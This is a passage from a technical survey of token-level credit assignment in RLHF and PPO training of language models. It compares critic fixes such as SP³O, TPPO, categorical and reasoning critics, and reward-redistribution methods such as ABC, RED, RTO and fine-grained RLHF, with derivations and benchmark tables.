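Squaring this and averaging over the $T$ tokens removes the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

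$$\text{critic's loss} = (R - \bar{v})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

The first part of the loss measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any rise or fall in the predictions adds to the loss.

For example, a correct four-token response might have $R = 1$ and true values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Predicting these values exactly gives a loss of 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from their average and 0.04 from their variance. Predicting 0.7 for every token gives a loss of 0.09.

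The true values still minimise the critic's loss. The critic can't predict from the first token whether a response will go well, because the same opening can lead to success or failure. Suppose the value is 0.5 after the first token, and the second token raises it to 0.9 half the time and lowers it to 0.1 the other half. Averaged over many responses, the true values give a loss of 0.17, while predicting 0.5 everywhere gives 0.25. With enough data, the critic should therefore learn the true values. But it can do so only by comparing responses that start alike, and long responses to the same prompt usually diverge early.

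Li and colleagues also point to the overlap between neighbouring positions. Two adjacent partial responses differ by only one token, so the critic represents them in nearly the same way. For the critic's final layer, the gradient at each position is

$$2(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the critic's internal representation of the text so far. If two positions have similar representations and errors of the same sign, their updates push in the same direction. The researchers found that gradients were very similar at nearby positions and less so at distant ones. A long response can therefore produce thousands of nearly identical updates, which may make its predictions more alike.

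These experiments used λ = 1 for the policy too. At lower values of λ, flattening could do more harm, as it did in the earlier four-token example.

### Training the critic at three positions

The remedy, Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization (SP³O), applies the critic's loss only at the tokens 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction for every token, and the policy update stays the same.

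To check whether this reduced flattening, the researchers compared predicted and true values after subtracting each response's average from both. This measures how well the critic follows changes within a response. SP³O's squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than PPO's at the 30%, 60% and 90% points of the response. SP³O trains on those positions, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. In six example prompts, however, its predictions also followed the true values more closely than PPO's over the whole response.

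The policy improved as well, especially at the smaller size. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

Training at three, four or eight positions earned more reward than standard PPO, but most of the benefit disappeared with 16 or 64 positions. Accuracy also depended on placement. Positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave an accuracy of 44.65%, while three random positions gave 36.59%, slightly worse than PPO.

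There is good evidence that SP³O works, but weaker evidence for why. Neither proposed cause easily explains the result for random positions. Three random positions limit the variance penalty just as much as three fixed ones, and they are also usually far apart. On average, the closest two are separated by an eighth of the response, or 500 tokens in a response of 4,000. Covering the end of the response may matter more. Removing the extra position at 95% lowered accuracy from 45.57% to 44.10% and raised a measure of repetitive text from 1.12% to 18.33%.

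### Adding up changes in the odds

SP³O changes which tokens the critic learns from, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed how the critic calculates its predictions. They first tested whether a standard critic could detect if a response's chances of success had risen or fallen between two points. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, about as good as guessing. In one response, the policy wrote a correct equation, then falsely claimed that it had only one solution. The true value fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

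Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) uses a property of success probabilities. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a value is the probability of success, and each new token is evidence about the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the change in the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

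Suppose the value is 0.5, which means odds of 1 to 1, and the next token is nine times as common in successful responses as in failed ones. The odds become 9 to 1, and the value rises to 0.9.

The TPPO critic produces a number at each position, adds it to the previous numbers, and converts the total into a probability. A change in the middle of a response therefore carries forward to all later predictions, unless later tokens reverse it. The critic still learns only from final outcomes, so TPPO needs no additional responses or labels. It uses cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. The true values have this additive form by Bayes' rule, but the critic is not guaranteed to learn the correct changes. The formula also assumes a reward of 0 or 1, so it does not apply directly to the open-ended scores of a reward model.

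To separate the critic's design from the rest of training, Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same fixed policy:

| Critic | Correct direction of change (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51 |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71 |

The improvement is small, yet the policy's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Better tracking of direction probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At λ = 1, a token's advantage depends on the critic's prediction at that point, not on how that prediction changes from one token to the next. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the Monte Carlo estimates at every position the researchers checked in AIME responses.

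Adding up the changes and training with cross-entropy both seem necessary. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy produced a better policy than standard PPO but a worse one than TPPO. Adding up the changes while keeping squared error made the policy deteriorate early in training. TPPO also outperformed PPO when the policy's λ was 1, 0.95 or 0, though the last setting used segments instead of tokens.

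### Predicting categories

*Start Classifying* (2026) makes a smaller change to the critic. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 bins covering the range of possible values, instead of outputting a single number. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities, and PPO uses it in the usual way. During training, a method called HL-Gauss spreads each target over neighbouring bins in a bell-shaped curve.

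According to the paper, the standard critic is in practice too optimistic about responses that are likely to fail. For partial solutions with a true chance of success below 50%, it had a Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, of 0.296, compared with 0.121 for the categorical critic. The paper does not argue that squared error is wrong in principle.

Overestimated values distort the advantages. If the critic predicts 0.7 when the true chance of success is 0.3, a failure gets an advantage of −0.7 and a success only +0.3. On AIME 2024, the standard critic's average advantage was −0.597 for incorrect responses and +0.227 for correct ones. With the categorical critic, both averages were about 0.46 in magnitude. The right balance depends on how often the policy succeeds, so the lower prediction error is better evidence that the critic improved than the equal magnitudes are.

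The researchers tested several targets with a 7-billion-parameter model to find out whether classification alone was responsible. The scores are averages over five mathematics competitions:

| Critic's output and target | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 |
| Two bins, for success and failure | 15.50 |
| 101 bins, all probability on one | 14.86 |
| 101 bins, probability split between two neighbours | 17.55 |
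| 101 bins, bell-shaped target | 18.74 |

Classification raised average accuracy only when the target covered neighbouring bins, which trains the critic to treat a prediction of 0.8 as closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. The two-bin critic did raise the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 38.48% to 45.67%, so it may have preserved rare correct solutions without making them common.

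### Reasoning before giving a value

The critics described so far make each prediction in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that this may not be enough computation. Earlier theoretical work constructed tasks whose values take more sequential steps to compute than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform in one pass. This result assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit. These are worst-case results, so they do not prove that judging a typical mathematics solution requires that many steps.

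The researchers therefore tested whether larger critics were more accurate. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied sharply between seeds. Critics that reasoned in text before predicting a value had lower errors at every size, and their accuracy improved steadily with size.

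Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) divides each response into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the critic reads the problem and the partial solution, writes out its reasoning, and rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt also gives the policy's size and recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. GPT-5, a much stronger model, made poor predictions without training on this policy. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

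Shan and colleagues first taught the critic to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, mainly to keep the length of its reasoning steady. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the actual outcome. During the main run, the critic kept learning alongside the policy.

They also repeated the test of ranking possible next steps, this time with different numbers of candidates:

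| Candidates | Chance (%) | Standard critic (%) | Reasoning critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The standard critic did better here than in Kazemnejad and colleagues' test, possibly because it had trained on a fixed policy until its predictions stopped improving, while theirs trained while the policy was changing. The reasoning critic was clearly better than the standard one, but it still failed to identify the best of eight steps two-thirds of the time.

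The policy improved only modestly. On six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC averaged 51.90%, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO and 50.22% for GRPO. Two more VC-PPO runs scored 51.23% and 50.93%, so GenAC's lead over the three-run VC-PPO average is about 1 point. The researchers report only one GenAC run, though its lead was still growing late in training.

GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per round as PPO. By the same estimate, VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much, assuming four completions after each segment and responses averaging 2,048 tokens. VinePPO's computation also rises steeply with response length, because longer responses have more segments and each completion is longer. The completions contain about 34 times as much text as the response at 2,048 tokens, and would contain about 137 times as much at 8,192 tokens. VinePPO's own experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

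### Which gains extend beyond mathematics

Most of these experiments trained the policy on mathematics, where a rule can check the final answer. Some also tested the trained policy on other subjects, and two trained it on other tasks:

| Method | Policy trained on | Results outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | Mostly mathematics | About level with GRPO at 16k: 48.8% against 49.4% on science questions, 12.8% against 12.6% on programming |
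| VinePPO | Mathematics only | None reported |
| SP³O | Mathematics only | Average on six general reasoning tests rose from 51.95% to 59.28% (4B) and from 64.38% to 66.37% (8B), compared with PPO |
| TPPO | Mathematics, number puzzles and scientific coding, in separate runs | Average coding score 7.0 points above PPO; puzzle scores 3.2 to 4.6 points above |
| Categorical critic | Mathematics and question answering with a search engine, in separate runs | Search average rose from 44.91% to 47.13%, compared with PPO |
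| GenAC | Mathematics only | None reported for the policy; the critic's error on science questions was about half that of a standard critic |

VinePPO's and GenAC's policy gains were shown only on mathematics tasks, as was VC-PPO's clear lead over GRPO. SP³O's gains carried over to other tests, but only TPPO and the categorical critic also outperformed PPO when trained on other tasks. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences, so it is unclear how much these fixes would help in RLHF. Such a reward model can score responses wrongly, and a critic that predicts its scores more accurately would also reproduce more of its errors.

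The size of each gain also depends on how well the researchers' standard PPO performed. The SP³O and TPPO papers tested the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same seven mathematics benchmarks, where it scored 23.6% and 23.1% before training. Standard PPO raised the score to 48.5% in the SP³O paper but only to 37.5% in the TPPO paper, which used different training problems. TPPO raised it to 45.9%, which is still below the SP³O paper's PPO baseline. The 11-point gap between the two baselines is larger than the gain from either repair at this model size, so we can't tell from the published scores which repair is better.

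## Spreading a single score over the response

A better critic is one way to get token-level credit from a single score. Another is to divide the score among the tokens before PPO computes advantages. The methods in this section need no new human labels, because they base the division on the reward model or on the comparisons used to train it. A denser reward makes each token's weight less noisy, but a badly designed one can train the policy to increase the extra rewards even when that lowers the score.

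### Which extra rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is then

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

They proved that this addition, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Several well-known failures of reward shaping came from bonuses that did not have this form.

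Suppose a trainer gives the policy a reward of 0.1 for every sentence that checks earlier work. The policy can increase its total reward by padding its answers with checks. If the trainer instead rewards changes in a potential that rises by 0.1 with each check and returns to zero at the end, the final drop cancels all the bonuses.

The payback follows from a telescoping sum. With no discounting, and a potential of zero once the response has ended, the rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to

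$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The response's total reward changes only by $\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt, so the ranking of responses to that prompt stays the same. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same sum to the turns of a conversation. Each turn receives the change in potential, and the last turn receives the final score minus the credit already given.

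The sum also shows the limits of shaping. At λ = 1, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from the total reward that counts towards a token's advantage. Since $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, it acts as a baseline. A critic trained on the shaped rewards learns $V - \Phi$ instead of $V$, so the potential cancels out of the advantage completely.

At lower values of λ, the one-step prediction error with shaped rewards and a critic $V'$ is

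$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) + V'(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[\Phi(s_t) + V'(s_t)\big]$$

This is the error that ordinary PPO would compute if its critic predicted $\Phi + V'$. Shaping therefore amounts to giving the critic a fixed first guess, $\Phi$, and training it to learn the correction, $V'$. Similarly, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for simpler algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values already include the potential. In PPO, a good potential should help most when the critic is poor and λ is well below 1.

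### Dividing by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides the score among the response tokens using attention weights that the reward model already computes. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, represents each position as a weighted average over other positions, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. ABC takes the weights that the reward model's last layer places on the response tokens when it produces the score, and rescales them to add up to 1. If a response scores 2.0, a token with a weight of 0.3 receives a reward of 0.6.

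The researchers compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with an even split, which gives every token the same share. The table shows the average reward over the course of training:

| Task | Policy | Ordinary PPO | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

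On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On dialogue, an automated judge preferred ABC's responses to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time. But splitting the score evenly, without using any information about which tokens matter, achieved most of the same gain in reward. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary PPO often found a good policy and then lost it, while ABC and the even split stayed stable. Much of the benefit on long responses may therefore come from giving reward earlier in the response, regardless of which tokens receive it.

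Chan and colleagues also report a much lower critic loss with ABC, which they take as a sign of more accurate value estimates. This evidence is weak, because ABC distributes the score over the response, leaving less reward to predict at later tokens. The critic's targets get smaller, so its squared error can fall even if its predictions are no better.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. A false sentence in an otherwise good answer still gets a positive reward, and that reward is large if the reward model attends closely to the sentence.

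### Dividing by changes in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, asked the reward model for a score after every token, and set each token's reward to the change:

$$r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{<t})$$

This needs no extra training, because a reward model already produces an output at every position and PPO normally ignores all but the last. In this example, the response has four tokens and the KL penalty is left out:

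| | Prompt only | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary reward | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| RED reward | – | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| RED reward from here on | – | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The RED rewards add up to 1.2, which is the final score of 1.5 minus the prompt's score of 0.3. Each number in the bottom row is the final score minus the score just before that token. RED is therefore potential-based shaping, with the reward model's running score as the potential.

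The researchers tested RED on question answering with the Nectar dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the table, the margin is the percentage of comparisons with the supervised model that each policy won, minus the percentage it lost, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Task | Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | Margin, PPO | Margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
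| Questions | LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED raised the reward model's score in all six cases. GPT-4's judgements of the responses became clearly more favourable in three and hardly changed in the others, including both with LLaMA3. On a third task, with separate models scoring helpfulness and harm, RED reduced the harm score in all four PPO comparisons and raised the helpfulness score in three.

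ABC scored lower on reward than ordinary PPO in all four comparisons that included it. On Nectar with LLaMA3, it ended slightly below the supervised model it started from. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not capture what drives the reward model's score.

### Dividing by log-probability ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measuring both against a reference model. The trained model implies a reward for any response, equal to a constant times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

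A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implied reward splits into a part for each token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, used these parts as a dense reward. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), trains a DPO model first and then runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

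plus an ordinary reward model's score at the last token. The second term is the usual KL penalty. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$, a token that the DPO model considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns about 0.035.

The log-ratio is more than a convenient way to split a sum. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and let $V^*$ be its value, including the penalty. For text, their equations give

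$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The ideal log-ratio is therefore the original reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the value of the best policy, $\pi^*$. A DPO model only approximates $\pi^*$, so its log-ratios are estimates of this shaped reward.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and ratings. The scores are win rates on two tests of instruction following, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

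| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, rewards paid once per sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and matched its score with about an eighth of the data. But the two methods also got their rewards from different models. Ordinary PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO used the DPO model and a reward model with 1 billion. The run that moved all of RTO's rewards to the last token is a fairer comparison because only the timing differs. It scored 5.9 points lower than RTO on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 lower on Arena-Hard.

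In the last row, subtracting the DPO total at the final token makes the response's total reward equal to the ordinary reward model's score. This version did about as well as full RTO, so most of the benefit came from shaping rather than from a better overall judgement of the response.

The researchers used λ = 0.95 for both PPO and RTO, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. A terminal score has almost no weight at the start of a response that long, whereas the token rewards take effect immediately. A run with λ = 1 would have shown how much of RTO's gain came from compensating for λ = 0.95.

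### RTO's sample-complexity argument

Zhong and colleagues also argue that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses needed to find the best one. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and every response is $H$ tokens long. Each token's reward is the log-probability that an excellent model gives it, and a response's score is the sum of these rewards. They assume that at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more under the excellent model. The smaller $\xi$ is, the more probable that response must be.

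A learner whose only information is total scores must try all $A^H$ responses. Token rewards allow it to rule out many at once. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the running total never rises as the response gets longer. Once it drops below $-\xi \log A$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner can discard every response with that opening. The paper concludes that $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ responses are enough. This count seems slightly low, because a good opening can have a bad branch at each of its $H$ positions, but an extra factor of $H$ would barely affect the comparison.

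For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a best response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, $\xi$ is about 6.4. The number of responses falls from about $10^{470}$ to about $10^{35}$, which is still far more than any training run could sample.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. One learner receives exact token rewards, which already contain detailed information about the best response. The pruning works only because no later token can earn a positive reward; in general, a response can recover from a poor opening. The learner with only total scores can't use similarities between responses, whereas PPO updates a neural network that can generalise from one response to another. The result shows that token rewards can be far more informative than total scores, but not how much faster PPO would learn with them.

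A second theorem concerns learning token rewards from comparisons of whole responses. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features. If the comparisons cover the kind of text that the best policy produces, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The algorithm in this theorem lowers its reward estimates where data is scarce. The practical version of RTO uses DPO instead, so the guarantee does not directly cover it.

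### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues' method, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. To estimate a sentence's influence, it makes up to three variants of the sentence, each with one word deleted, and measures how the reward model's score for the whole response changes. It then sets the sentences' shares with a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A small network sets the tokens' shares within each sentence.

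In practice, S2T-RLHF uses these shares to adjust the advantage instead of paying separate rewards. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $w_t$ is a token's share, the token's advantage is

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}\right)\right]$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average share and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the shares matter. The clipping keeps any single token from receiving an extreme weight.

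The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%, with the rest tied. Against ABC, it won about 52% and lost 38%. Against a method that divides the score using Shapley values, another rule from game theory, it won about 48% and lost 43%.

In the same judge's comparisons, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a slightly wider margin than its lead over ordinary PPO. It beat the token-only version by about 49% to 42%. Dividing the score by sentence may make training more stable, but these comparisons give little evidence that it improves the responses by itself.

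*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) isolates the effect of dividing credit more finely. It starts with a model that scores each reasoning step. Giving every token its step's score raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing the same scores unevenly among the tokens in each step raised it to 53.8%. However, the result depended on which neutral token the method compared each token with. The scoring model's padding token gave the 53.8%, but using the end-of-turn token instead reduced accuracy to 50.3%, which erased the gain from the finer division.

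### When the same total gives a different update

The training objective is the average total reward, so dividing the score differently doesn't change the best policy as long as each response's total stays the same. *RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over segments of reasoning, treats this as a requirement and points out that several GRPO variants reshape rewards without meeting it. But a fixed total doesn't guarantee that PPO moves towards the best policy.

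PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards, which is valid if the token cannot affect earlier rewards. But when the program divides the score after the response is finished, an earlier token's share can depend on later tokens.

Suppose the first token of a two-token response is fixed, and the policy chooses between two options for the second:

| Second token | Score | First token's reward | Second token's reward |
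|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Option B | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Option A gives the better response, but training favours B because PPO credits the second token with 0.20 for A and 0.42 for B. Choosing A also raises the first token's reward from 0.18 to 0.80, but PPO leaves that increase out of the second token's credit. Sampling more responses would not correct the error. Neither would a perfect critic or a different λ, because the baseline is the same for both options and no rewards follow the second token.

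ABC can have this problem because both the score and the attention weights come from the finished response. Chan and colleagues present a proof that ABC is potential-based shaping, but their potential uses the final score and final attention weights. The current text determines these only if it has one possible continuation, as when the model always chooses the most likely token. PPO samples its responses, so the proof doesn't apply as written.

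Leaving part of the score at the end reduces the bias. If ABC distributes half the score and gives the other half at the last token, the second token's reward is 0.60 for A and 0.51 for B, which is the right order. In the film-review experiment, however, reward rose steadily as ABC distributed more of the score, and was highest when it distributed all of it, so the bias did not outweigh the benefits in that task. The bias might have contributed to ABC's poor results in the RED experiments, though nobody has tested this.

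The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Keeps the original total? | Is each token's reward settled once the token is written? | Scores unfinished responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | No | No |
| RED | Yes, apart from a constant for each prompt | Yes | Yes |
| RTO | No, it adds the DPO model's implied reward | Yes | No |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted | Yes | Yes | No |
| S2T-RLHF | Roughly keeps the average advantage | No | No |

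RED and the RTO variant that subtracts the DPO total meet both conditions. Full RTO avoids the bias from later text, but it optimises a different total, so its best policy may differ from the original best policy.

S2T-RLHF has a related problem. Each token starts with the advantage of the whole response, so no earlier rewards are lost, but the weights depend on the finished text. Suppose a token makes no difference to the reward, and half of the responses containing it have an advantage of +1 and half have −1. If its weight is 1.5 in the good responses and 0.5 in the bad ones, its average advantage is +0.5 when it should be zero. Clipping and mixing limit this error but do not remove it.

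Other recent methods also reweight the advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses weights that average 1 over a response, and *ARCA* (2026) uses weights that sum to 1. These rules keep the total weight constant but can still change the average gradient. Even if a token's raw weight depends only on earlier text, dividing by a total for the whole response makes the final weight depend on later tokens too.

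### Can a reward model score half a response?

RED avoids the bias by using the reward model to score unfinished responses, which the model was not trained to do. In the example from Huang and colleagues described earlier, the reward model's scores fell as low as −7.04 partway through a response whose final score was 0.65.

If the running score were still −7.04 just before the end, RED would give the end-of-text token a reward of 7.69, almost regardless of the quality of the answer. This would not change the best policy, because the per-token rewards form a telescoping sum. At λ = 1, the error would only add noise to the advantages. At lower values of λ, it could push the policy to stop early until the critic learned to correct for it. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of pressure towards short responses when the critic started as a copy of the reward model. An ordinary critic can unlearn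 these starting values, but RED keeps them in the reward, so its critic has to keep offsetting them.

DPO's token ratios have a firmer basis. A language model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1 at every position, so if the model's implied rewards were correct for all complete responses, this rule would determine the correct value for every token. A standard reward model has no such link between its final score and its earlier outputs. With limited data, however, a DPO model can rank whole responses fairly well and still divide the credit badly among their tokens.

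Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards. But this noise was independent for each token, so it averages out over many responses. Averaging would not remove the error of a reward model that consistently undervalues unfinished text, because the same error recurs in every batch. Comparing RED's running scores with Monte Carlo value estimates would have tested the scores' accuracy directly, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

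## Judging sentences, segments and steps separately

The methods for spreading a score use a reward model trained to judge finished responses. Reward models can instead be trained on smaller pieces of text, so that their scores are meaningful before the response ends. The training data can be new labels from people who mark faults within a response, or ordinary comparisons of whole responses, from which the model must infer how good each piece is.

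### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark where a response went wrong and in what way. They trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error:

| Error | Unit judged | Reward for each unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
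| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole response | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

The choice of units was based on how well labellers agreed. Two people marking the same response seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a particular sentence, or part of one, contained an error.

The rewards enter PPO at the last token of each unit:

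$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ is the kind of error, $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th unit for that kind, and $w_k$ is the weight. The first term is zero at every other token. The factuality model gives 0.5 at the last token of a sentence that passes and −0.5 at the last token of one that fails. The rest of PPO stays the same.

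The first experiment tested only the timing of the reward. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. One PPO run received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so they are potential-based shaping.

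| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| PPO, one reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, a reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is measured by taking the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt and averaging over prompts. Sentence rewards reduced it more than a single final reward did and harmed fluency less, even though the continuations had at most 48 tokens, so no token was far from the final reward.

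The second experiment used questions that need a paragraph-length answer, with passages supplied for reference. The policy was T5-large, fine-tuned on 1,000 written answers. The researchers collected error labels on about 2,800 further questions, and the same workers also compared pairs of responses to train an ordinary reward model. The automatic scores were:

| Training | Text without relevance errors (%) | Sentences without factual errors (%) | Completeness score |
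|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.053 |
| PPO, one preference score | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.101 |
| PPO, three reward models | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 |

These scores come from the three reward models, which gives the policy trained on them an advantage. Human ratings of 200 responses also favoured the fine-grained policy, but less decisively. Raters found its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 wins to 49), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

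This comparison also changes two things, because the fine-grained policy gets rewards more often and separate rewards for different faults. Only the toxicity experiment tests the effect of more frequent rewards alone.

Using several rewards creates trade-offs between them. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but also less factual and less complete. Removing the relevance model made answers 76% longer, as the policy copied large parts of the passages. This happened partly because the factuality reward favours longer answers, an effect the relevance model had counteracted. If 75% of sentences pass, an average sentence earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25, so adding sentences of ordinary quality raises the total reward.

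### Choosing the unit

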